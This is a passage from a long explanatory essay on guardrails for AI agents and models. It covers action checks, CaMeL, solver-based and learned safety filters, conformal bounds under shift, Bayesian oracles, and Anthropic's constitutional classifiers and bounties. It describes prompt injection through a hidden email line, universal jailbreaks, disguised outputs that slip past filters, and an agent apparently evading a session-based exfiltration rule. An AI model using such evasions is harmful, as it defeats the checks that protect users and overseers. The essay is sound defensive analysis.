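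Both models are old, and the drop from 52 to 20 percent between them suggests that newer ones would break fewer rules without checks. But a company that can lose a patient database in one bad call has reason to rule out that call, however rare it is. On 50 medical tasks written to provoke a violation, GPT-5 without checks committed a violation in 62 percent of runs.

One of the airline checks still has a gap. Before cancelling a ticket, the code compares the ticket's owner with a user ID that the agent supplies. If a caller persuades the agent that he is the ticket's owner, the agent may supply the owner's ID and the comparison will succeed. The airline can close this gap by taking the ID from the customer's login, which the agent can't change.

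### Keeping instructions apart from data

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Suppose an employee asks the shop's agent to read a supplier's email and send the latest invoice to the accounts department. The email contains a line in white text telling the agent to send all invoices to another address. A language model receives the employee's request and the email as one stream of text, and it may follow the attacker's instruction.

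CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, prevents this by splitting the work between two models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the design. A "privileged" model reads only the employee's request and writes a plan, which here would be to open the email, find the invoice and send it to accounts. A "quarantined" model reads the email and extracts the invoice, but cannot use tools. A separate program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and records where each piece of data came from. It checks this record against a security policy before every tool call.

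The hidden line can't add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never sees the email. An attacker might still corrupt the data the plan uses. If the employee had asked the agent to reply to "the address given in the email", the quarantined model might return the attacker's address. The interpreter would have recorded that this address came from an untrusted source, and a policy that invoices go only to addresses in the company's directory would block the call.

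This proof is also about actions and doesn't depend on what the models are like. It requires a correct interpreter and a policy that covers the dangerous flows. It doesn't guarantee that the extracted data is true, so if the policy allows refunds based on customers' emails, the false story about the torn coat will still reach the refund tool.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, while completing a "comparable" share of tasks. CaMeL's design prevents it from completing some tasks. If the employee says "do whatever the supplier asks in this email", the privileged model can't plan the steps because it doesn't read the email. Each policy also blocks some legitimate calls, such as sending an invoice to a new accountant who isn't in the directory yet.

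*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, covers several similar systems that label data as trusted or untrusted and track the labels as the agent works. It also covers one in which a second language model writes the security policy from the user's request. The company then doesn't have to write rules, but it loses much of the guarantee. The code may enforce the policy perfectly, but nobody has proved that the policy is right. Hong and colleagues class such systems with the neural guardrails.

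### A theorem that is nearly a definition

The preprint *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the induction to agents and treats the model as an adversary that knows every rule and is cleverer than any person. The model must submit each action as a structured record. Ordinary code translates the record into a logical formula, and a solver looks for values that satisfy the current state, the action and the safety rules together. If there are none, the system blocks the action.

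The main example is an agent that transfers money. The state consists of the amount sent so far (initially 0), the limit (initially 500) and the agent's privilege level (initially 1). The rules are that the amount sent must not exceed the limit, and that the limit may differ from 500 only if the privilege level is at least 10. An attacker might split a large transfer into small ones or try to raise the limit. Either way, some step would break a rule, and the system would refuse that step.

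Wu and colleagues prove that every reachable state obeys the rules, using the same induction as for the shop's running total. But in the transfer example they define an action as executable if and only if the state after it satisfies the rules. That definition makes the theorem nearly a restatement, because a system that only moves to permitted states is never in a forbidden one. The same proof would work for an arbitrary rule, such as a ban on sending money on Tuesdays. The theorem's value depends on three premises that the induction can't establish.

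**The gateway must check every action, one at a time.** If the shop's gateway receives two $400 refund requests on the $600 order at the same moment and checks both against a running total of zero, it approves both and pays $800. An employee who issues refunds from another screen could also exceed the limit. Wu and colleagues assume that no action bypasses the check and that actions arrive in sequence.

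**The formula must match what the action does.** The solver looks for one outcome that fits the rules, but a proof must cover every possible outcome. The two are equivalent when the formula fixes the outcome completely, as it does for a transfer of $300 on top of $100. But if the agent asks to send £400 and the formula doesn't include an exchange rate, the solver can choose a rate at which £400 is less than $500, and the system approves a payment that actually costs more. Engineers can avoid this by having the solver search for an outcome that breaks a rule, and approving the action only if there is none.

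**The rules must capture the harm.** In another of the paper's tests, an agent spends 12 rounds trying to carry confidential data from a company's internal network to the internet. Once the agent has read a confidential file, the system marks the session and refuses to connect it to the public network, and the agent eventually gives up. But the five rules in this test track sessions, not copies of the data. An agent that saved the data in an ordinary file could perhaps start a new session, read that file and go online without breaking a rule. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the system proves only that the written rules aren't broken, not that the agent behaves safely, and they write that it suits a few firm prohibitions better than broad commercial policies.

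They present their experiments as illustrations. In the money-transfer test, their system scored 100 percent with all five models that produced valid runs. A language model acting as judge scored between 43 and 100 percent, and a checker that looked at each transfer separately scored 50 percent with four of the five. Their solver took less than half a millisecond per decision, compared with about 15 seconds for the judge. The separate-transfer checker's poor result is a good argument for keeping a running total, but a weaker one for using the solver, since the shop's gateway would catch the same split transfers with one addition and one comparison.

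### The safe set, exact and learned

For refunds and following distances, people worked out by hand which states were safe. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, has a general definition of the *safe set*, which contains every state from which at least one way of acting avoids failure for ever.

To compute it, engineers first define a margin ℓ(*s*), which measures how far a state *s* is from failure. It might be the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget, and it is negative once failure has occurred. For each way of acting π, they find the smallest margin that the system would ever reach. The value of the state is the best of these results:

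*V*(*s*) = max over π of (min over time *t* of ℓ(*s*ₜ)).

The safe set consists of the states where *V*(*s*) ≥ 0. The car one metre behind the parked lorry has a positive margin but a negative value, because every available action ends in a crash.

From any state in the safe set, at least one action leads to another state in the set. A *safety filter* can therefore allow each action the agent proposes unless it would lead outside the set, in which case the filter substitutes a safe one. If the engineers know *V* exactly, the filter is sound and complete, meaning that it blocks every action that makes failure unavoidable and permits all the others.

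Nobody can compute *V* exactly for an agent whose input is a web page or a long conversation. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) trains a small language model to estimate it. The resulting guardrail, ReGuard, reads a text description of the situation, predicts whether an action will lead to failure later, and proposes an alternative if so. It learns by trial and error in a simulator.

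In one test, a language model steers a simulated car between obstacles by choosing left, right or straight on. With the ReGuard guardrail in charge, the car hit something or left the road in 18.8 percent of runs. GPT-5, at its minimum reasoning setting and with no special training, failed in 59.4 percent. A version of ReGuard that received the car's true position failed in 13.2 percent, so the text description accounts for only part of the failures.

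The learned guardrail is a large improvement, but the induction no longer works, because it needs every approved action to leave the car in a state from which it can recover, and an estimate of *V* can be wrong. Among the actions after which ReGuard's own recovery failed, its monitor had recognised only 56 percent as unsafe, so it overestimated ReGuard's ability to recover. The training method also departs from the exact definition in two ways. It gives less weight to the distant future, because otherwise the learning might not converge, and it averages over what might happen next, so a good average can hide a small chance of a crash.

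Developers therefore have to measure a learned safety filter's error rate, as they do with any neural guardrail, and the measurement holds only for situations like those in the simulator. Pandya and colleagues also note that many kinds of agent have no reliable simulator to learn from.

The idea of the safe set is still useful without the proof. The researchers trained a second guardrail, modelled on Meta's Llama Guard, to predict only whether the next step would cause a crash. It stopped the simulation when it detected danger, so it recorded few crashes, but the car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail. Adding a good recovery policy hardly helped, because the warning came too late for the car to turn away. ReGuard predicts further ahead and intervenes while the car can still avoid the crash.

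In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) describe a trade-off between how much behaviour a guardrail covers and how strictly it can enforce its limits. Their system supervises language models in small talk, in autism therapy at home and in calming conflicts at school. It checks each proposed reply against constraints and rejects or redirects the reply if necessary, much as a robot's safety layer would. They don't claim a formal guarantee for it, because the system can't be certain of the state of a conversation and social norms are hard to turn into exact conditions.

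## The case for statistical guarantees

Developers who can't prove that a system never fails may still be able to prove a limit on how often it fails. Supporters of this approach think that such a limit is enough, and that no one can get a stronger guarantee for a complex system.

### Provable probabilistic safety

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, argue for statistical guarantees on AI systems that act physically, such as self-driving cars and robots. They reject two alternatives. Proving that a car is safe in every scenario takes too long, because the number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. Simplifying the world in the proof saves time but classes far too many situations as dangerous. Testing in a simulator is feasible but may underestimate the risk, because the simulator differs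 from real roads.

Some proponents of statistical guarantees want developers to prove that the *residual risk*, the probability of failure averaged over the scenarios a system will meet, is below a threshold θ. Such thresholds already exist for aircraft (one failure in a billion flight hours) and for robots that handle objects (one in 10,000 items). Developers would lower θ as they improved the system.

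Under the proposal, engineers first prove formally that the system never fails in some scenarios, then use statistics for the rest. Suppose proofs cover 99 percent of the scenarios a car meets. If 3,000 test runs in the remaining 1 percent produce no failure, the 3/*n* rule puts the failure rate there below one in 1,000, so the overall rate is below one in 100,000. Without the proofs, establishing that bound would take 300,000 runs. The refund gateway could work the same way, with code guaranteeing the $500 cap and statistics covering the judge model's verdicts on smaller claims.

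He and colleagues prove that the risk outside the proven region is below θ if four quantities add up to less than θ:

- the failure rate in simulation;
- the sampling error in that rate;
- the error from differences between the simulated and the real system;
- the error from differences between the simulated and the real environment.

More simulated runs reduce only the sampling error. Distribution shift affects the guarantee through the last quantity, which He and colleagues admit is hard to measure. They think most features of an environment stay stable for long periods, so engineers would rarely have to refit the simulator. Engineers would still have to repeat the verification after every update to the AI. The proposal doesn't cover malware or attacks on the hardware.

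### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* bounds errors without a simulator. It needs only a sample of past cases with known answers and a model that scores cases. Suppose the shop wants to catch at least 95 percent of fraudulent refund requests, and its judge model scores each request for how honest it looks.

1. The shop collects *n* past requests that turned out to be fraudulent and that played no part in building the judge. Their honesty scores are the *calibration scores*.
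2. It chooses α, the share of frauds it can tolerate missing, and rounds (*n* + 1)(1 − α) up to a whole number *k*.
3. It takes the *k*th smallest calibration score as its threshold.
4. It refuses every new request that scores at or below the threshold.

With *n* = 999 and α = 0.05, *k* is 1,000 × 0.95, so the threshold is the 950th smallest score. The next fraudulent request brings the number of scores to 1,000. The proof requires the new score to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The shop refuses the request if its score is among the 950 smallest, which has a probability of 95 percent. Ties can only raise this probability.

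The theorem holds even for a poor judge. A judge that scored requests at random would still catch 95 percent of frauds, but it would also refuse 95 percent of honest customers. The guarantee is an average over all frauds, so if one fraud in 20 concerns furniture, the shop could miss every furniture fraud and still meet its target.

The method returns a set of possible answers, and *coverage* is the probability that the set contains the right one. The shop refuses a request whenever "fraud" is in the set, so its coverage is the share of frauds it catches.

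Some commercial models return only "block" or "allow", with no score to set a threshold on. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) choose between prompts instead. They generate many prompts for a judge model, test them all on the same labelled attacks, and calculate an upper bound on the share of attacks each one misses. Among the prompts whose bound is below a chosen limit, they pick the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests. The best of 20 prompts may just have been lucky on the test, so each bound has to hold with more confidence. With 20 prompts, this raises the bound for a prompt that missed none of *n* attacks from about 3/*n* to about 6/*n*.

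Jawad and colleagues tried this on four datasets of prompt injections and attempts to extract confidential information. The chosen prompts stayed within the limit on fresh cases, but those cases came from the same datasets as the calibration cases, so the experiments don't test what happens after a shift. *C-SafeGen* (2026) bounds the risk of unsafe output from a language model using conformal methods, which also assume exchangeability.

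### What a shift does to the bound

Exchangeability fails when fraudsters change their methods. The *total variation distance* ε between the old and new distributions of frauds is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two. So if the shop caught a fraud with probability at least 1 − α under the old distribution, it catches one with probability at least 1 − α − ε under the new one. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.10, the new probability is at least 85 percent.

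Suppose 10 percent of next year's frauds use a new trick and the rest stay as they were. The distance is then at most 0.10. If the judge misses every fraud that uses the trick, the shop catches 95 percent of the other 90 percent, or 85.5 percent in total, so the bound is close to the worst case. But the shop has to know ε to use the bound, and it can't measure how common a trick will be before anyone has tried it.

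Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, a single-author preprint, proves that any system with at least one failure is exposed to such a shift. Let μ be the distribution of cases, let *b* be a case on which the system fails, and let δ_b be the distribution that always produces *b*. For any η between 0 and 1, define

μ′ = (1 − η)μ + ηδ_b.

Failures have a probability of at least η under μ′, because μ′ gives *b* alone at least that probability. For any event *S*, μ′(*S*) − μ(*S*) = η(δ_b(*S*) − μ(*S*)). Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the total variation distance between μ and μ′ is at most η. A shift of size η is therefore enough to give failures a probability of at least η.

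Majumdar overstates the result in concluding that "arbitrarily small" shifts can invalidate a claim of broad competence. The theorem requires η to be larger than the failure rate that the claim allows. If a system may fail in 5 percent of cases and actually fails in 2 percent, the total variation bound implies that no shift smaller than 0.03 can raise its failure rate above 5 percent. Developers can guard against small shifts by leaving a margin between the actual and allowed failure rates.

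A margin offers little protection against an attacker, because nothing keeps the attacker's η small. A fraudster who finds one story that works can submit it every time. The new distribution then consists of that story alone, ε is close to 1, and the bound guarantees nothing.

Accidental shifts can be much milder than the worst case. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets thresholds for blocking unsafe tool calls by agents, with a 2 percent limit on violations. When the researchers gradually added noise to the detector, one fixed threshold exceeded the limit only once the shift reached a distance of about 0.41. By Majumdar's lemma, a shift aimed at the threshold's failures could exceed the limit at a distance of just over 0.02.

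Developers can also cause a shift when the inputs stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, calibrated eight small language models on a multiple-choice test, aiming for 90 percent coverage. They varied only the models' numerical precision and temperature, a setting that controls how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible answers. Coverage averaged 90.2 percent when the settings in use matched those in calibration, but 63.9 percent, with a low of 50.8, when they differed. In other combinations of model, test and settings, coverage hardly fell or even rose. The shop could therefore lose its guarantee by switching to a compressed version of the same judge, and it would have to recalibrate to find out whether it had.

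### Reweighting the calibration cases

If developers know exactly how the inputs have changed, they can restore the guarantee by giving some calibration cases more weight than others. Suppose furniture accounted for 10 percent of the shop's calibration frauds and now accounts for half of all frauds. When the shop recalculates its threshold, each furniture case counts 5 times (0.5/0.1) and each non-furniture case counts about 0.56 times (0.5/0.9). These weights are *density ratios*, the probability of an input now divided by its probability at calibration.

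The method requires that the ratio is accurate for every input and that the right verdict on any given input hasn't changed. It doesn't work for inputs that could not have appeared in the calibration sample.

In another single-author preprint, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) estimated the ratios for four neural guardrails and aimed for 90 percent coverage. In one test, the new inputs were harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased.

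| Guardrail | Coverage before the shift | After, without reweighting | After, with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Reweighting had almost no effect for three of the four guardrails. To estimate the ratios, Leong trained a simple classifier to tell old messages from new ones, using the hundreds or thousands of numbers with which each guardrail represents a message. With so many numbers and only 300 calibration messages, the classifier could separate old from new perfectly. Every calibration message then received the lowest permitted weight, so they were all weighted equally, as they would have been without reweighting.

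Leong then compressed the representations to 32 numbers and tried again with real jailbreak prompts (messages written to get around a model's safety training). Coverage rose from 55.5 to 88.5 percent for Llama Guard and from 69 to 89.5 percent for ShieldGemma. Leong didn't repeat this for the paraphrased prompts.

These tests violated one of the method's conditions. The calibration messages were all harmless and the new ones were all harmful, so the mix of right answers changed along with the wording, and the theory gives no guarantee in that case. The failure to estimate the ratios is more worrying, because it produces no error message. He et al. suggest estimating density ratios to measure the gap between a simulated and a real environment, which may run into the same problem.

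Two other papers propose ways to make reweighting more reliable. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) regularises the calculation and reports better coverage than the standard method on questions from new subjects. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) relies on a classifier that estimates the probability that a case belongs to each group, such as shoes or furniture. The guarantee holds only if these probabilities are accurate.

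### Adjusting as cases arrive

Adaptive Conformal Inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, doesn't need density ratios. The developer changes the tolerance α after every case. With a target of 5 percent, each fraud the shop misses lowers the tolerance by 19 small steps, and each fraud it catches raises the tolerance by one. The tolerance stays level only if the shop misses one fraud in 20. If it misses more, the threshold tightens, and in the extreme case the shop refuses everybody. The long-run miss rate therefore settles at 5 percent whatever the fraudsters do.

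But the guarantee holds only if the shop learns the right answer after each case, and the shop rarely finds out whether a customer it refused was honest. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so a fraudster could wait until the threshold has loosened and then make his largest claim.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) addresses the resources needed to obtain correct answers. In one experiment, a small classifier sorted prompts into one safe category and 13 risk categories. The classifier was trained only on plain prompts, and its accuracy fell from 78.5 percent on those to 59.1 percent on adversarial rewrites. Coverage still stayed above the theoretical bound, but maintaining it took more resources on the adversarial prompts.

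### Preparing for a list of shifts

Developers who can list the possible shifts in advance can prepare for the worst of them. Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrate separately for each combination of settings and then use the largest of the resulting thresholds. This threshold includes every answer that a combination's own threshold would have included, so coverage is at least 1 − α for every combination on the list. However, it also produces larger sets of possible answers, which for the shop would mean refusing more honest customers.

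The proof doesn't cover shifts that nobody listed. The shop could calibrate on shoes, furniture and electronics, but it has no examples of a trick that will first appear next year.

A threshold may carry over to new conditions anyway. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* calibrated on three of the four task suites in AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, and tested on the fourth, which has different tools. Separate thresholds for each field of a tool call kept violations under 2 percent in all 24 conditions, while a method that controlled only the aggregate risk did so in 12. But when attacks no longer copied text exactly, a threshold built to recognise word-for-word copies had a violation rate that averaged 4.8 percent and reached 60 percent in the worst case. After recalibration on the new attacks, the separate thresholds kept the rate below 0.1 percent.

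Recalibrating in time requires noticing that the attacks have changed. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, built an alarm for this. For each new prompt and each known attack method, they calculate roughly what share of the method's calibration prompts look at least as unusual as the new one. A small share is evidence that the prompt didn't come from that method. The alarm sounds after three checks in a row in which no single known method explains the last ten prompts well.

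The alarm detected 45.8 percent of new attack methods, and a version that uses the whole history of prompts detected 64.8 percent. Adding either version to an existing guardrail raised the share of originally successful attacks that were flagged by 7 to 10 percentage points. Until ten prompts have arrived, the ten-prompt alarm uses those available, but it can't sound before the third, so it can't help against an attacker who succeeds with the first.

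### A bound from cautious theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a bound that doesn't require future cases to resemble past ones. They assume instead that the true theory of how the data arise is on a list of candidates.

Suppose the shop has three theories about a customer's claim. Each theory has a *prior* probability, which it had before any evidence, and a *posterior* probability, which also reflects how well it has predicted the evidence. The posteriors are 70, 25 and 5 percent. Under these theories, the chance that paying would be a mistake is 1, 4 and 60 percent respectively. The average risk, weighted by the posteriors, is 4.7 percent, so a guardrail that blocks payments with a risk above 10 percent would allow this one, even though the real risk is 60 percent if the third theory is true.

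The proposed guardrail uses the highest risk predicted by any theory that is still plausible. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction *r* of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The third theory has a posterior of 5 percent, and the combined posterior is 100 percent, so it stays if *r* is 0.05 or less. The guardrail then uses a risk of 60 percent and refuses the claim.

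Bengio and colleagues prove that if *r* is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this highest prediction is at least as large as the true risk at all times and for all actions. The proof relies on the true theory having generated the data, which makes its posterior unlikely to fall far. On average, the reciprocal of that posterior doesn't rise, so the probability that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. If it never grows that much, the posterior stays above δ times the prior, and therefore above *r*, so the true theory stays on the list of plausible ones.

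This argument does not require independent data or a stable distribution. If fraudsters change their methods in the spring, the bound still holds, as long as the true theory describes that change.

The guardrail becomes stricter as the list of theories grows. With three equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, *r* has to be below 1/60. With a million, it has to be below one in 20 million, and almost any theory that the evidence hasn't ruled out can block an action.

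Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown rewards, and a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. The true theory is always one of 1,024 candidates. Even so, with *r* close to 0, the range that the theorem covers, the guardrail refused almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With *r* close to 1, it refused few actions and the agent often died. In between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average.

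Outside a game, developers can't be sure the true theory is on the list. If a new kind of fraud fits none of the shop's theories, the estimated risk may be 1 percent under all of them, and the guardrail will then approve the payment. When the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, but these may still underestimate the harm.

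The data may also fail to distinguish between two theories. "This signal means that harm occurred" and "this signal means that the sensors recorded harm" lead to the same predictions as long as the sensors work. If *r* is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories with high probability. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the guardrail can then refuse the first attempt to tamper with them.

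Exact posteriors over a realistic list of theories would take far too much computation, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to estimate them. They leave open how to correct for the network's errors and how to stop an agent from learning to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

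## The case for guardrails that are tested and updated

Companies that sell AI systems already use neural guardrails that have no proven limit on their errors. They train a filter, pay people to attack it, and fix the weaknesses those people find.

The strongest argument for guardrails that are tested and updated is that they cover harms nobody can define in a formula. Code can check whether a refund exceeds $500, but nobody has written code that decides whether an answer about chemistry would help someone make a weapon. A list of banned words would block a student's homework and miss a dangerous request that used other words. Even when requirements were written down, ordinary code couldn't enforce about a quarter of those Hong and colleagues examined. A trained filter can classify any text, and developers can measure its errors. When an attack gets past the filter, developers can add examples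 of it and retrain the filter, perhaps within days, without changing the main model.

### From a written policy to a score

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described in detail how it builds such a filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-English list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. The chemical-weapons example lists acquiring restricted chemicals as blocked and explaining high-school chemistry as allowed.

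A language model then writes requests and answers for every category. The developers create more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They then train another language model on all the examples to score how likely any text is to be harmful.

The system blocks whatever scores above a threshold. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. One threshold might catch 90 of these and refuse 500 harmless requests, while a stricter one catches 99 and refuses 5,000. Catching nine more harmful requests would then mean refusing 4,500 more harmless ones, which may be worthwhile for weapons but not for rude language. The list of allowed content can improve both numbers, because training on examples of harmless chemistry helps the filter distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. Sharma and colleagues found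 this list essential for limiting needless refusals.

### Filters on questions, answers and activations

An *input filter* scores the user's message before the model answers. An *output filter* scores the answer while the model is writing it and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold. The output filter has to react quickly because it can't take back words the user has already seen. In one of Anthropic's trials, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the filter flagged an answer, and at first this looked like a successful attack on the filter.

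Attackers also got past an output filter that didn't see the question by having the model disguise its answers, sometimes so that they made sense only alongside the question. The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), therefore uses an *exchange classifier*, which scores the answer together with the question.

A *probe* uses the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. This adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. For one mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues put the figure at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter. They average the score over neighbouring tokens so that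 one odd word doesn't stop a harmless answer. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents its model from another company usually doesn't have.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by *red-teaming*, which means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses. They gave participants ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to all ten. They focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to make a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell which answers are wrong. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype was far too strict to use, because it refused about 44 percent of ordinary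 traffic.

The researchers then built a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. They tested it against automatically generated attacks, including techniques absent from the training data. The attacks succeeded 86 percent of the time against the model's own safety training and 4.4 percent with the filters added. The filters increased computing costs by 23.7 percent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the method, reports that this increase was not statistically significant.

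Anthropic also invited the public to attack a version of the system for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. The low average in the automated test couldn't rule out such a jailbreak.

The public test favoured attackers in two ways. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in real use it could have updated them and investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

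### A cheaper successor

Anthropic rebuilt the system in stages. In the final design, a probe scores every exchange and passes the most suspicious 5.5 percent to a separate exchange classifier. The system then combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's systems also use a quick filter, which recognises sensitive topics, before a check that uses more compute.

The table compares four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

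| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak, and it used a small fraction of the computing power needed earlier. The evidence that it is harder to break than the first design is weaker. Testers found 14 serious vulnerabilities across those two designs. If both had been equally easy to break, there would still have been about a 15 percent chance of finding at most one of the 14 in the final design. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions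 and prizes partway through the series. They report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and substantial effort.

In a like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073 percent with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design to a final rate of 0.05 percent. They compare the final rate with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025, which makes the improvement look larger. Refusals also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate filters. A chemistry teacher may therefore run into refusals much more often than one time in 2,000.

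### Making attacks too expensive

In June 2026, NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, proposed this cycle of attack and repair as the general model for securing AI systems. The NIST scientist behind the proposal, Apostol Vassilev, uses a theorem to argue that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Red teams would search constantly for new attacks, and developers would keep updating the guardrails against them. Operators would also prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. NIST's goal is to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) points out that the theorem doesn't show attackers how to find prompts that work, and concludes that updating the rules with newly discovered attacks "may be effective".

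Some companies already work this way. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes how one paid red-teaming programme immediately followed another in May 2025. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the software company 1Password, recommends that any change to a model or its prompts should automatically trigger a standard set of attacks.

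Updates can increase the effort attackers need to maintain access, even if new weaknesses are as easy to find as before. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours to discover. If it works for a year, the attacker has spent about 16 minutes for each day of access. If the developer notices and fixes the weakness after four days, that rises to 25 hours.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart and finds that experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the better-protected one. A jailbreak can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions while applying two kinds of attack that had worked on the older filters. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one and 32.3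 percent with the other. Guessing would score about 25 percent. The researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

However, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the 40-fold increase applies only to certain models and kinds of request. Protection also varies between companies, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

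Attacks still take only modest amounts of time and money in absolute terms. Red-teamers reported an average of 27 hours to find a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's older design and 100 hours for the one that beat the exchange classifier. The four winners of the public test received $55,000 between them. Amounts like these may deter a curious teenager, but a criminal group or a government could easily supply them. Attackers can also share a jailbreak, so only one of them has to find it. There is good evidence that attacks on the best-protected models have come to require more time and money, but not that they require more than a determined attacker can spend.

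Limiting the damage makes an attack less profitable. A fraudster has little reason to spend 30 hours tricking the shop's judge model if the cap limits him to one $500 payment, but he has good reason if the same trick works on 20 orders before the shop notices.

Noticing failures is difficult, though. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* summarises a NIST report on monitoring AI systems in use, which lists scattered logs, gradual declines in performance that are hard to detect, and a lack of accepted standards. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a later NIST workshop raised problems with containment. Disconnecting one machine may not stop a compromised agent that has access to many services, and investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because the same system can behave differently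 the next time. The shop might recover a fraudulent refund, but some damage is permanent, such as an attacker learning how to build a weapon.

### How much extra layers add

Developers also hope that several imperfect filters will work well in combination. On a sample of prompts from red-teaming Sharma and colleagues' prototype, attacks succeeded about 14 percent of the time against the model's safety training alone. An input filter reduced this to 2 percent, and adding an output filter reduced it to 0.5 percent.

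Three filters that each miss 10 percent of attacks would together miss 0.1 percent if they failed independently, as in the example of the car's two obstacle detectors. But if 2 percent of attacks exploit a weakness the filters share, such as a rare language missing from all their training data, those attacks would get past all three. One in 1,000 of the other attacks would also get through, for a total of about 2.1 percent, 21 times the earlier figure. Halving each filter's miss rate on the other attacks would only reduce the total to 2.01 percent, and it would stay at 2 percent or above until the shared weakness was fixed.

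Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a single-author preprint, proves the general result. Let γ be an upper limit on the probability that a shared weakness affects a case. In all other cases, the filters fail independently, with miss rates of at most ε₁, ε₂ and so on up to ε_k. The probability that all of them miss is then at most

γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × … × ε_k.

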